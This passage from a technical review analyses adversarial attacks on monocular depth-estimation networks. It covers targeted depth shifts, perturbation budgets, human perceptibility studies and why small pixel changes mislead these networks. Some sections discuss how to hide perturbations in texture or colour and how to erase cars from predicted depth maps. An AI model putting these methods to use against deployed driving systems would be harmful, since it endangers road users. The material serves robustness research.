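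The squared loss may be one reason why the objects stopped short of 100 m. Suppose an object covers 1 percent of the image and has to move from 20 m to 100 m. It initially adds 0.01 × 80², or 64, to the mean squared error, while a background with an RMSE of 4.22 m, the clean error of ResNet-18, adds about 18. The first steps therefore mostly move the object. Once the object reaches 80 m, it adds only 4, and the attack lowers the loss more by reducing errors in the background. The training data may also limit the attack, because KITTI contains few measured surfaces much beyond 80 m and the networks were therefore rarely trained to predict such distances.

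In one image, Zhang and colleagues varied the target distance for a black car that the model had estimated to be 11.4 m away. The resulting average depths ranged from 4.4 m (2.6 times closer) to 80.8 m (7 times farther). A pole elsewhere in the scene kept its shape in the depth map.

That pole is also the main evidence that the rest of the scene stayed the same. The average depth inside the mask does not measure the background, and it can hide uneven results within the object. If half of a car moved to 140 m and the other half stayed at 20 m, the average would be 80 m. Future studies could avoid both problems by reporting the error against the target separately inside and outside the mask.

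### Why local targets are harder to reach

Changing the predicted depth of an object alone is harder than changing it along with the rest of the scene, because many changes to the image affect both the object and the background. Let a be the gradient of the object's average predicted depth with respect to the image, and b the same gradient for the background. To first order, an attacker who wants to change only the object's depth needs a perturbation v that makes a·v large while keeping b·v at zero.

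The cost is easiest to calculate if the attacker limits the Euclidean length of v to ε. Without the condition on the background, the object can move by at most ε‖a‖. With it, the maximum is

ε‖a‖ · √(1 − c²),

where c is the cosine of the angle between a and b. If c = 0.95, the object can move only 31 percent as far as before, and if c = 0.99, only 14 percent. Holding the background's average still is also the mildest version of the requirement. A real target fixes the depth of each background pixel, and every additional condition can reduce the object's movement further.

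The loss also makes it harder to change the depth of a small object alone. The relative L1 loss starts at 0.11 if the target depth map moves the whole scene 10 percent closer, but at 0.0011 if it moves only a pedestrian who covers 1 percent of the image. An average background error of 0.11 percent would then cancel everything the attack could gain by moving the pedestrian. The attacker can give the object's pixels more weight, but the background will then move more.

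A local target can also contradict the rest of the picture. If the target moves a car from 10 to 11 m but leaves the road under its wheels at 10 m, the car no longer stands on the road. Wong and colleagues suspect that local targets are difficult because depth networks depend on global context. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), a study of camouflage for cars, similarly describes depth networks as relying on the overall layout and recovering from fine local disturbances. The study uses this description to justify its choice of loss but does not test it. The camouflage covers only the car, yet it produced a much larger depth error when the optimisation included the depth network DPT than when it included only object detectors (56.68 against 7.92, in unstated units).

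### Which targets are out of reach

When a network's output is continuous, we need to define what it means for a target to be out of reach. *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (2022) fixes the perturbation budget and minimises the distance between the attacked output and the target. It uses the remaining distance to measure the attack's strength. It measures the network's robustness separately, as the distance between the attacked output and the original output under the same budget. Both measures also suit depth maps.

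The remaining distance to the target depth map only shows what one attack achieved, and a better optimiser might get closer. The results on Monodepth2 prove that an attack can change the scale by 10 percent at a budget of 0.02. They make it likely, but do not prove, that a vertical flip is impossible at that budget, since the same procedure did produce horizontal flips and whole substituted scenes.

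Those two targets look more ordinary than the vertical flip. A mirrored street is still an ordinary street, and a substituted scene is a depth map that the network produces for some photograph. A vertically flipped street has the road at the top, which resembles nothing in the training data. How ordinary the target looks may therefore matter as much as how far it is from the clean prediction.

Many networks end with a function that keeps the predicted depth within a fixed range, so no perturbation, however large, can produce a depth outside it. An attacker should check this range before choosing a target distance such as 100 m.

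### Targeted attacks since 2025

Most recent targeted attacks change something other than the pixels of a finished photograph. *BiTAA* (Zhang, Zhou and Yin, 2025) alters a 3D model of a car made of many small coloured blobs called Gaussians. Each blob has 14 adjustable numbers for its position, size, rotation, colour and opacity. A program renders the car from several viewpoints, and the gradient passes from the depth network through the renderer to these numbers.

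The attacker chooses a direction s, which is +1 for farther and −1 for closer, and a size β. In the region around the car, the attack minimises the average of

(log d_adv − log d − s·β)²,

where d_adv is the depth after the attack and d is the clean prediction. A shift of β in the logarithm multiplies the depth by e^β, so equal shifts in the two directions are equal in proportion, unlike changes of plus and minus 10 percent. The results followed the chosen values closely:

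| Chosen size β | Achieved shift, farther | Achieved shift, closer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.018 | −0.021 |
| 0.04 | 0.042 | −0.048 |
| 0.06 | 0.059 | −0.061 |
| 0.08 | 0.083 | −0.082 |
| 0.10 | 0.102 | −0.108 |

At the largest setting, the car appeared about 11 percent farther away or 10 percent closer. Zhang, Zhou and Yin report the same pattern for Monodepth2, DPT-Large and the first version of Depth Anything. Attackers can therefore also control the output of at least one general-purpose model by following its gradient.

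The result is not directly comparable with a 10 percent change under a pixel budget. The depth loss covers only the region around the car, which removes the main difficulty of a local target. The changes to the image were also much larger, with a perceptual difference (LPIPS) of about 0.54 between the rendered images and the originals, on a scale where 0 means identical. The attack was also hiding the car from an object detector, which may account for part of that difference.

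In *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) added bounded perturbations to photographs to attack VGGT, a large network that predicts 3D points, depth maps and camera positions from one or more images of a scene. Their target places every 3D point at the origin of the coordinate system, so it doesn't require editing the clean prediction. The loss is the average distance of the predicted points from the origin.

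In a case study with PGD, the distance between the attacked and clean point clouds rose from 0.02 to 1.82 within 20 iterations. The loss did not include the depth maps, but they deteriorated too because VGGT computes all its outputs from shared features. Song and colleagues measured success mainly as distance from the clean output, so any large error would score well, not only the chosen collapse. A perfect miniature of the scene would also satisfy their loss, yet it would show no error if an evaluator rescaled the prediction.

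The same problem affects attacks that scale the depth of the whole scene when the model predicts only relative depth, as with Depth Anything V2. For such models, a target distance of 100 m has no meaning without a known scale and shift. An attack can still aim to erase an object, because alignment cannot separate the object from its surroundings again.

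## Perturbation size and what people can see

Wong et al., Zhang et al., and Hu and Okatani all treat their perturbations as too slight for people to notice. Yet the largest budget in these three studies, 0.2, is 100 times the smallest, 0.002, if both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The budgets on one scale

Multiplying a budget on the 0 to 1 scale by 255 converts it to brightness steps.

| Study | Budget, 0 to 1 | Budget, steps of 1/255 |
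|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, smallest | 0.002 | 0.51 |
| Belousov and colleagues | 0.012 | 3 |
| Wong and colleagues, largest | 0.02 | 5.1 |
| Lao and colleagues | 0.031 | 8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.063 | 16 |
| Hu and Okatani | 0.05 to 0.2 | 13 to 51 |

The last two rows are less certain because neither study gives its pixel scale. Hu and Okatani's budget of 0.1 is about 25 steps if pixels run from 0 to 1, but would be about 5 if they added the perturbation after a fivefold normalisation like VNL's.

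### What saving the image removes

An 8-bit file stores pixel values in whole steps of 1/255. At a budget of 0.002, no value may move by more than 0.51 steps, and rounding to the nearest step erases any change below 0.5. A change therefore survives only if it uses at least 98 percent of the budget, and rounding then enlarges it to a full step, almost twice the budget. Saving the file can thus remove most of the perturbation and push the rest over the limit. At a budget of 0.02, rounding shifts each value by at most half a step out of about five, so much more of the attack should survive.

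Rounding pixel values to whole numbers matters only if the attacker has to deliver an image file. An attacker inside the software can pass fractional values straight to the network, and Wong and colleagues' published algorithm has no rounding step.

The effect of rounding also depends on perturbation size in attacks on classifiers. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, rounding rarely affects FGSM with a budget of 0.1 but matters for much smaller perturbations. Bonnet, Furon and Bas, in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, found that rounding has a large effect on these small perturbations and designed a rounding method that preserves the attack. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to decide whether to round each fractional value up or down. Either method could help a depth attack, but a budget of half a step would still have to increase to a whole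 step.

### Measures of size and similarity

Let vᵢ be the change to value i, on the scale from 0 to 1, and N the number of values in the image.

- **Maximum change (L∞ norm):** the largest |vᵢ|, which is what the budget limits. It ignores how many values change and where they are.
- **L1 norm:** Σ|vᵢ|, which researchers often divide by N to get an average. A few large changes can hide among many small ones.
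- **L2 norm:** √(Σvᵢ²). Large changes count for more, but their position still makes no difference.
- **PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio):** 10·log₁₀(1/MSE) decibels, where MSE = (1/N)Σvᵢ². Higher means more similar. PSNR is the L2 norm on a logarithmic scale, so it has the same blind spots.
- **SSIM (structural similarity):** a comparison of average brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, with 1 for identical images. People usually compute it on grey versions, which can hide a change of colour, and the average over all windows can hide one conspicuous area.
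- **Learned perceptual distance (LPIPS):** the difference between the features that a pretrained network computes for the two images. It takes no account of the screen or the viewing distance.

A perturbation that changes each value by at most 3/255 has a PSNR of at least 38.6 dB. The minimum occurs when every value changes by the full 3/255, which gives an MSE of (3/255)² = 0.000138. Belousov and colleagues report roughly 40 dB for their attacks, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 2.55/255, close to the 3/255 limit. The minimum PSNR is 34.0 dB for a budget of 0.02, 30.1 dB for 8/255 and 24.0 dB for 16/255.

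Wong and colleagues' perturbations use less of the budget. At the 0.02 limit, they report an average L1 size of 0.016 for a 10 percent change of scale and 0.0326 for a horizontal flip. The sizes are probably sums over a pixel's three colours, since the second is larger than the change allowed in any single colour value. If so, each value changes by an average of about 1.4 steps for the change of scale and 2.8 for the flip, out of a possible 5.1.

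None of the pixel norms matches human vision well. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) gives the example of shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel, which people would hardly notice but is a large change in any of these norms. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) shows a similar problem with the maximum change. Judging by example images, perturbations from a sign attack, which spreads its changes evenly over the image, became visible when the largest change reached about 15 steps, while those from another attack, BFGS, became visible only at about 100 steps.

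Perceptual measures do not establish whether people can see a perturbation either. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on detectors of AI-generated images, reports an average SSIM of 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. It avoids calling any of these perturbations imperceptible because neither SSIM nor LPIPS establishes a threshold of visibility.

### The 28-person study

Wong and colleagues showed 28 participants 40 pairs of images and asked whether the two images in each pair were the same. In 20 pairs, one image carried a perturbation with the largest budget, 0.02, made to change the scale by 10 percent or to flip the scene horizontally or vertically. The other 20 pairs were identical. On average, a participant identified one of the 20 perturbed images, or 5 percent.

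This is direct evidence on an actual depth attack, but the description of the study is only a few sentences long. It omits how often people called identical pairs different, and the 5 percent is hard to interpret without that number. If they also called 5 percent of identical pairs different, they were guessing. If they did so for only 1 percent, about 6 of the 560 identical pairs, they could see something but were reluctant to report it. Under the standard model of such judgements, rates of 5 and 1 percent imply that they could pick the altered pair out of two about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing.

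*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (2022) describes a better design, in which experimenters recruited 50 people, estimated the true and false detection rates for each perturbed image, and corrected for bias. At one small perturbation size, accuracy was 51 percent, compared with 50 percent for chance.

Wong and colleagues also leave out the screen, the viewing distance, the time allowed and the size at which the images appeared, all of which can determine whether people see a perturbation. One degree of visual angle spans about 42 pixels on a monitor with 0.25 mm pixels viewed from 60 cm, and about 87 on a phone with 0.06 mm pixels viewed from 30 cm. The finest possible pattern, which alternates from pixel to pixel, therefore has 21 cycles per degree on the monitor and 44 on the phone. Normal eyesight resolves about 30 cycles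 per degree, so a person might see the pattern on the monitor but miss it on the phone.

The result applies to one attack and one budget. A sign attack at 0.02 would usually use more of the budget and might be easier to see. The study also has no results for 8/255 or 16/255, and it reports only a single average, so readers can't tell whether participants spotted the larger flip perturbations more often than the scale perturbations.

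### Tests at 4, 8 and 16 steps

For larger budgets, the evidence comes from attacks on other kinds of network. Three recent studies measured how often people noticed the change.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) concerns models that answer questions about images. Participants labelled 50 single images, half of them clean, as clean or perturbed. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers saw face photographs side by side with their perturbed versions and had to say which was perturbed or that both were the same. For *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) recruited 330 people online. Each person judged 50 images of 224 by 224 pixels, which were ten bird photographs in five versions, one clean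 and the others perturbed with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps.

| Study | Noticed at 4/255 | Noticed at 8/255 | Noticed at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* | – | 27.4% | 42% |
| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* | 35% | 60.8% | 88.3% |
| Redgrave and Czajka | over 50% | over 80% | – |

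Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. Redgrave and Czajka showed their participants an example at 8/255 beforehand, so they knew what to look for, and the clean version of each picture was in the same set. Four out of five images were perturbed, which also favoured anyone inclined to answer "perturbed". In the face study, some of the 35 percent correct at 4/255 may be real detections, although the paper treats the result as chance because guessing among three answers would give 33 percent. Every pair contained a perturbed image, so "both the same" was always wrong, and someone who saw no difference and said so would have scored zero.

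The pattern of the perturbation also affects how visible it is. In a second test for the 2026 study, ten people viewed 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. All the attacks had a budget of 16. Participants picked 84 percent of the images from one attack, 54 percent from another and about 30 percent from each of the other two. They had been told that half the images were clean, but all 40 were perturbed. The percentages therefore rank the attacks and do not measure detection, but they show that perturbations with the same budget can differ greatly in visibility.

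Perturbations were also easier to notice at 16 steps than at smaller budgets in two older studies. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), detection of two attacks was at the chance level of 50 percent with a budget of 12 and about 60 percent with a budget of 16. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people rated image pairs from 1 (no visible difference) to 3 (visible and annoying). The average was below 2 for budgets of 1 to 8 steps and above 2.5 for 16 and 32. An average just below 2 can still mean that most people saw the change.

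Removing the pixel budget does not necessarily make an attack less visible. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 ratings of "unrestricted" attacks, which may change an image in any way but are meant to keep it looking natural. People easily told the altered images from real ones, although earlier papers had called such attacks imperceptible.

### Hiding the change in texture and colour

Noise is easiest to see on a clear sky or a smooth wall, where nothing else varies. SSIM partly captures this effect. Suppose a perturbation raises half the pixel values in a small window by 5 steps and lowers the other half by 5. If the window shows a plain wall, its SSIM falls to 58.5/(58.5 + 25) = 0.70, where 58.5 is a standard constant in the formula and 25 is the variance of the perturbation. If the window shows foliage whose brightness already varies with a standard deviation of 30 steps, the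 SSIM is 0.99.

An attacker can use this by giving each value its own budget, ε·mᵢ, where mᵢ is near 0 on smooth areas and 1 on textured ones. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) changes only areas where the image's local entropy, which is low on plain surfaces, is above a threshold. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) allows changes everywhere but makes them vary smoothly on flat areas, while letting them be noisy on textured areas and sharp across edges.

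To first order, an attack with a separate budget εmᵢ for each value can change the loss by at most ε·Σmᵢ|∂ᵢL|, where ∂ᵢL is the loss gradient for value i. If half of the total absolute gradient lies on smooth surfaces and mᵢ is 0 there, the attack loses half its strength. The attacker can recover it by doubling the budget in textured areas, where people are less likely to notice. Roads, skies and bare walls fill much of a typical depth image, so excluding them could weaken the attack considerably. Wong and colleagues' perturbations lay mostly along object boundaries, which hide noise fairly well, but were also concentrated on the road.

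Perturbations can also be harder to see if they change colour rather than brightness, because the eye resolves fine detail better in brightness. A common formula for brightness is 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B. Raising red by 5 steps and lowering green by 2.5 leaves the result almost unchanged, whereas raising all three colours by 5 raises it by 5. An attacker could add a term to the loss that penalises changes in brightness. However, JPEG files often store colour at reduced resolution because the eye resolves it less finely, so saving the image as a JPEG could erase a fine colour pattern.

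The attacker can also choose where to put the perturbation. *IAP* (2025) places a small patch where people are least likely to notice it, and 28 participants detected 4.2 percent of these patches, compared with 94.5 percent for an ordinary patch attack. For depth estimation, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) keep the patch in *SAAM* similar to a natural picture, such as a painting, using SSIM to measure the similarity.

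### Which depth attacks have earned the word "imperceptible"

Wong and colleagues' attack has the best claim to being imperceptible, at least for still images and budgets up to 0.02, because they tested it on people. The claim is weaker than the 5 percent figure suggests because the false-alarm rate is missing.

Belousov and colleagues' perturbation budget of 3/255 is probably also hard to see. It lies between 2/255, where Redgrave and Czajka found that people did poorly at detecting the changes, and 4/255, where a majority noticed them. Its root-mean-square change of 2.55 steps is also smaller than the estimated average change in Wong and colleagues' horizontal flips. But nobody showed these images to participants, and a PSNR of 40 dB can't replace that test.

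Detection rates at Lao and colleagues' budget of 8/255 range from 27 to over 80 percent, so their attack needs its own test before anyone calls it invisible. Zhang and colleagues describe their changes as "very subtle" but did not test whether people notice them. If their budget of 16 is in brightness steps, the recent studies suggest that between 40 and 90 percent of viewers would notice. Hu and Okatani also assumed that their changes were invisible, and most of their budgets are even larger on the 0 to 1 scale.

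## Why small changes to the image move the predicted geometry

A perturbation with a budget of 0.02 barely changes how a car looks, yet it can shift the car's predicted distance or erase the car from the depth map. The five main explanations overlap, but each yields a testable prediction.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Many tiny effects add up | The effect grows steadily with the perturbation, and random noise of the same size does little |
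| The network depends on a few cues | Perturbations gather where those cues are |
| The network depends on distant context | Changes far from an object alter its depth |
| The network has learned a usual layout | Targets that break the layout resist attack |
| The network uses patterns that predict depth but mean nothing to people | Another network can learn depth from the perturbations alone |

### Small effects that add up

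In the earlier illustrative calculation, aligned changes had far more effect than random ones. Xie and colleagues found the same contrast when they shuffled their segmentation perturbations.

This explanation also fits the gradual flip that Wong and colleagues produced by scaling up a perturbation. Their attack optimised only the full-strength result, so its loss did not require the stages in between to be orderly.

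If the network were strictly linear, a perturbation at half strength would move each disparity halfway to its target value. Suppose a car on the left has a disparity of 20 pixels and the empty road at the mirrored position has 4. Both places would then have a disparity of 12, so the map would contain two faint cars. The published pictures cover only five strengths. They make a sudden switch of the whole scene unlikely, but they are too coarse to confirm this averaging.

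Two perturbations of one photograph, optimised separately to make the scene appear closer and farther, nearly cancelled when added, so they were almost the same pattern with opposite signs. At least in that photograph, one pattern seems to control the predicted scale of the scene, and reversing it reverses the effect.

The effects of many small pixel changes add up, which explains why a small budget can be enough, but not which pixels an attack changes most or why flipping the predicted geometry horizontally succeeds at a budget where flipping it vertically fails.

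### Edges and the point where objects meet the road

The perturbations that rescaled a scene were concentrated on object boundaries and the road, in similar places whether they moved the predicted scene closer or farther. Wong and colleagues concluded from this that the networks rely on edges for scale. The attack used plain gradient descent instead of steps based only on the gradient's sign, so the size of the perturbation at each pixel roughly shows how sensitive the network is to that pixel.

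The perturbations gather on the car's outline and on the road, and pasted-car experiments by van Dijk and de Croon suggest why these places matter. In all four convolutional networks they tested, including MonoDepth, the predicted distance depended on a car's vertical position in the image and not on its size. Such a network has to locate the point where the car touches the ground.

Removing the interior of a pasted car made no significant difference to MonoDepth's depth map, but removing its side and bottom edges made the car disappear. Van Dijk and de Croon then varied the bottom edge of a simple shape across 60 background images. A black edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the predicted distance within 10 percent of that for a realistic object. A white edge did not, although it contrasted with the road about as strongly. The network apparently relied on something like the shadow under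 a car. Painting a black shadow under the fridge and the dog that MonoDepth had missed made both appear in the depth map.

The perturbation budget of 0.02 is too small for the attack to work simply by tampering with this cue. Van Dijk and de Croon changed the edge's brightness in steps of 0.1, five times the whole budget. A perturbation this small also cannot visibly move an edge. With the road geometry used earlier, a car 15 m away touches the ground 70 pixels below the horizon, and that contact point would have to rise by about 6 pixels for the car to appear 10 percent farther away. The attack must therefore change the network's internal response to an edge that stays where it is. Dependence on a cue can explain where the network is sensitive, but many small effects still have to add up there.

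Colour had much less effect on MonoDepth. Converting the images to grey raised the absolute relative error only from 0.124 to 0.130, while replacing each object with the average colour of its class raised it to 0.244. A perturbation hidden in colour that leaves brightness unchanged might therefore lose much of its effect on this network, although nobody in these studies tested that.

### Which cues do transformer-based models use?

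Current estimators typically start from a pretrained vision transformer, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. A transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them, whereas a convolutional network builds up its features from small neighbourhoods. The two could therefore depend on different cues.

*Deep Digging into the Generalization of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2022) tests depth networks on 697 KITTI images redrawn as watercolours, as pencil sketches and in the style of other pictures. These changes destroyed the original texture, and the convolutional networks produced unrecognisable depth maps. The transformer's maps stayed generally reliable but lost details such as pedestrians. The paper concludes that convolutional networks rely on texture and transformers on shape. *A Study on the Generality of Neural Network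 Structures* (2023) applies the same three changes to a range of models and describes the same difference.

Danier and colleagues later tested 20 vision models on six individual depth cues. They froze each model and trained a small network, called a probe, to solve tasks from the model's features, such as finding the horizon or deciding which of two objects was larger in reality. Depth Anything V2 ranked first overall and DINOv2 was in the top five, but no model did well on all six cues. Recent models pretrained on single images were weak on texture gradient, the way a texture looks finer with distance. A successful probe shows that the features contain a cue, but not that the model uses it to predict depth.

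Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2026), in *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs*, came closer to testing whether models use pictorial cues. They built scenes with five similar objects, one of which was larger or smaller than the others and stood at a different depth. From one camera position, all five appeared to be at the same depth. The researchers then added cues one or two at a time. For example, raising the camera put nearer objects lower in the picture, and moving the odd object made its apparent size informative.

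They mainly tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and used Depth Anything V2 as a baseline. Depth ordering was more accurate whenever height in the picture or relative size was available as a cue. The vision-language models scored close to chance, so this pattern probably comes mostly from Depth Anything V2. If so, that model uses apparent size as well as position, unlike the four older networks that van Dijk and de Croon tested.

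A sharper test would use images in which the cues conflict. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes suitable ones, where size or vertical position can suggest the wrong depth order. Running Depth Anything V2 on these images could show which cue its predictions follow.

DINOv2's features did well in the cue tests, yet a depth network built on its smallest version made very large errors under Belousov and colleagues' attack. This is evidence against reliance on one cue being the main reason for the vulnerability, because if it were, models with more cues should resist attack better. More cues may improve accuracy on unaltered images without making any of those cues hard to disturb.

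### Context far from the object

The main evidence for this explanation comes from Wong and colleagues, who confined perturbations to either the inside or the outside of an object's mask. Perturbations outside the mask could erase part of the object, while those inside did not always erase all of it.

The outside attack is good evidence that surrounding pixels matter, because it left the object itself untouched, but it does not show how far away those pixels can be. The network combines neighbouring pixels at every layer, so a change just beyond a car's outline can affect the car's predicted depth even if the rest of the street has no influence. Repeating the attack with a progressively wider untouched gap around the object would show how far the influence extends. It would also answer the question Wong and colleagues raise in their introduction of whether someone could make a car vanish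 by altering a billboard.

The failures of the inside attack are weaker evidence, because the attacker also had far fewer pixels to change. A car of 80 by 50 pixels covers 4,000 of the 122,880 pixels in each image, so an attack confined to the car can change only about a thirtieth as many values as one confined to the rest of the image. Some of the failures could therefore have occurred simply because there were fewer small changes to add up.

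Current models also use context. For *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected 468 photographs of street art and other flat pictures that look three-dimensional. They cropped each photograph in four ways, which removed much of the surrounding scene. In their opening example, Depth Anything V2 predicted a flat road from the full photograph but predicted raised obstacles from the crop. Depth Pro, Marigold and three other models also predicted structures that were not there.

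To measure the effect, Nguyen and colleagues calculated how much the predicted depth curved on surfaces that were flat or nearly flat. The score was about 861 with the illusions and 54 after they had edited the illusions out. Adding random noise to the edited images raised the score to at most 65. The predictions evidently depend on the surroundings, but cropping a photograph is a drastic change that also removes the evidence a person would use to recognise the painting as flat. This experiment does not establish that a faint perturbation of the surroundings would have the same effect.

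*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) comes closer, with perturbations limited to 8/255. Disrupting the attention in a transformer encoder significantly raised the depth error of models that use DINOv2. Targeting only the encoder's final features was less effective. Attention carries information between distant patches, so the result fits the context explanation. However, attention also carries information between neighbouring patches, and the attack disrupts both.

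### Layout learned from the dataset

To find out why vertical flips failed on driving scenes, Wong and colleagues turned the photographs themselves upside down. The network still predicted small depths in the bottom half of the image, which now contained the sky, and large depths in the top half, which contained the road and cars. It had learned where near and far surfaces usually appear in KITTI, and these learned positions outweighed much of the image content. Vertical flips were easier on the indoor network VNL, which fits this explanation.

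Van Dijk and de Croon found that when the horizon in KITTI images moved by 10 pixels, the horizon in MonoDepth's depth map moved by only about 6 on average. All four networks they tested underestimated changes in camera pitch and roll, which suggests that they partly rely on the camera being fixed.

General-purpose models train on far more varied images, but they may still rely on the camera being upright. In the tests by Nugent and colleagues, all nine models were less stable under camera roll than under new lighting. Instability scores averaged 0.42 for roll and 0.18 for lighting. In one tilted image, Depth Pro placed the middle of a fish closest to the camera, although the head was closest. The evaluators scored one object per scene after fitting the scale and usually the shift, so the scores reflect the stability of the object's predicted shape more than the layout of the whole scene.

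A learned layout makes some attacks harder, because the perturbation has to overcome it, but it may make others easier. MonoDepth filled in flat road where it failed to detect the fridge and the dog, so an attacker who wants to erase a car may only need to suppress the signs of the car for the network to fill in road there too.

People show a similar bias. In *Human-like monocular depth biases in deep neural networks* (Kubota and Fukiage, 2025), 742 participants estimated distances in indoor photographs from NYUv2 and tended to judge points lower in the image as closer than they were. Among the 64 depth networks studied, the more accurate ones partly shared human errors. However, *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness* (2025) found that in driving scenes, the errors of highly accurate models often followed a different pattern from people's.

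If people also expect points lower in the image to be closer, that expectation alone cannot explain why imperceptible changes mislead a network. However, Wong and colleagues only asked their 28 participants whether two images were the same, so they did not test whether the changes affect people's judgments of distance.

### Hu and Okatani's masking experiment

Earlier work suggested that depth networks use much the same parts of an image as people do, yet perturbations that people cannot see still mislead the networks. To explain this, Hu and Okatani guessed that the attacks work through the other parts of the image, which contribute little to a normal depth estimate.

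To test this, they used a second network, G, that produces a saliency map. This is a mask with high values at the pixels that matter most for depth. They trained G to minimise

ℓ(y, N(x ⊙ G(x))) + λ · (average size of G(x)),

where N is the depth network, y is the reference depth, and ℓ measures the depth error. The first term keeps the prediction accurate, and the second removes as many pixels as possible. They then attacked N on NYUv2 with FGSM and compared the RMSE with and without masks:

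| Input to the depth network | No attack (m) | Budget 0.05 (m) | Budget 0.1 (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 0.555 | 1.055 | 1.139 |
| Mask computed from the attacked image | 0.683 | 0.813 | 0.943 |
| Mask computed from the clean image | 0.683 | 0.696 | 0.712 |
| Mask computed from the attacked image, attack aimed at N and G together | 0.683 | 1.052 | 1.108 |

An attack at a budget of 0.1 raised the error by 0.584 m with the full image, but by only 0.029 m with the mask from the clean image. The mask also reduced the RMSE under ten-step attacks at a budget of 0.2, from 2.107 m to 0.743 m. Hu and Okatani concluded that the attacks work mostly by perturbing unimportant pixels.

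The last row of the table weakens that conclusion. When the attacker accounted for the mask, the error rose by 0.425 m, nearly three quarters of the increase for the full image. The masked system was also vulnerable, but the attacker had not designed the original perturbation for it.

The clean mask may also have succeeded for another reason. Removing most of an image changes the network's internal responses, so a perturbation tuned to the full image may no longer have the right signs. A mask could therefore weaken the attack even if the important pixels had carried much of its effect. Hu and Okatani did not compare their mask with a random one that removed the same number of pixels.

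Their aimed attack does not prove that the important pixels are vulnerable on their own, either. G computed its mask from the attacked image, so the attacker could mislead the depth network, move the mask to the wrong pixels, or both. A cleaner experiment would leave the whole photograph visible and perturb only the important pixels, then only the unimportant ones, optimising each perturbation separately. Wong and colleagues did this with object masks, and it would work equally well with saliency maps.

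Hu and Okatani also noticed that their perturbations looked random and did not follow the saliency map. They suggested this was because the attack limits the size of each change but not the number of pixels it changes. This is reasonable because sign steps alter important and unimportant pixels equally.

The network can predict depth fairly well without most of the image's pixels, but those pixels still influence its prediction when they are present. An attacker can therefore add to the error by changing many pixels that contribute little to accuracy. The experiment does not show that the more important pixels are safe from attack.

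### Patterns that mean nothing to people

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that classifiers learn two kinds of feature, robust and non-robust. Both help predict the right answer in ordinary images. Robust features still do so after a small perturbation, but non-robust features, which people cannot make sense of, can then indicate a wrong answer. On this view, an attack changes evidence that is useful for classification but that people do not use.

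In their main test, described in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), they trained classifiers on adversarial images labeled with the attacker's chosen classes. For example, they perturbed a picture of a dog until a classifier called it a cat, then added it to the training set labeled as a cat. If the chosen labels are random, the visible animal doesn't help predict the label, so any clue must come from the perturbation. Classifiers trained this way still did well on ordinary images, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that help to identify real cats.

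Later papers disagree about what these patterns are:

- *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of meaningful features, such as a cat's whiskers. MonoDepth's dark strip under a car would fit this description. A shadow is a sensible sign of an object, but a person would not need it to notice a fridge in the road.
- *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful in general. If they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good representations of images from them alone.
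- *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial examples do not use such features at all. It calls them adversarial bugs, blind spots that belong to one particular set of model weights.

Hu and Okatani linked the theory to depth estimation by treating important pixels as robust features and the rest as non-robust ones. This matches the theory only approximately, because the features Ilyas and colleagues describe are patterns, and two patterns can occupy the same pixels. For example, the outline of a car and a faint texture on top of it might both affect the predicted depth, and no pixel mask could separate them.

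A direct test for depth would adapt the dog-and-cat experiment. Researchers could perturb each street photograph until a network predicted the depth map of another, randomly chosen street. They would then train a new network on the perturbed photographs, paired with the substituted depth maps, and test it on unperturbed photographs. Most streets have a similar layout, so the new network would have to be more accurate than one that always predicts the average depth map. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Hu and Okatani ran this test.

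Testing a perturbation on other networks gives the best available clue to whether it exploits predictive patterns in the training data or a bug in one network's weights. Networks trained on the same data should learn many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that exploits those patterns should also work on other networks, while one that exploits a bug should not. Wong and colleagues' perturbations mostly failed on networks other than the one they had attacked, which fits the bug explanation better.

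## Attacks on other models, other images and real cameras

A white-box attacker needs the model's weights, the exact photograph and control over every pixel value. Zhang and colleagues, however, published perturbations that quadrupled the error of a network whose gradients they had not used. Three months later, Wong and colleagues considered their own attack harmless in practice, because each perturbation took seconds to compute and did not work on other networks.

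### Transfer between depth networks

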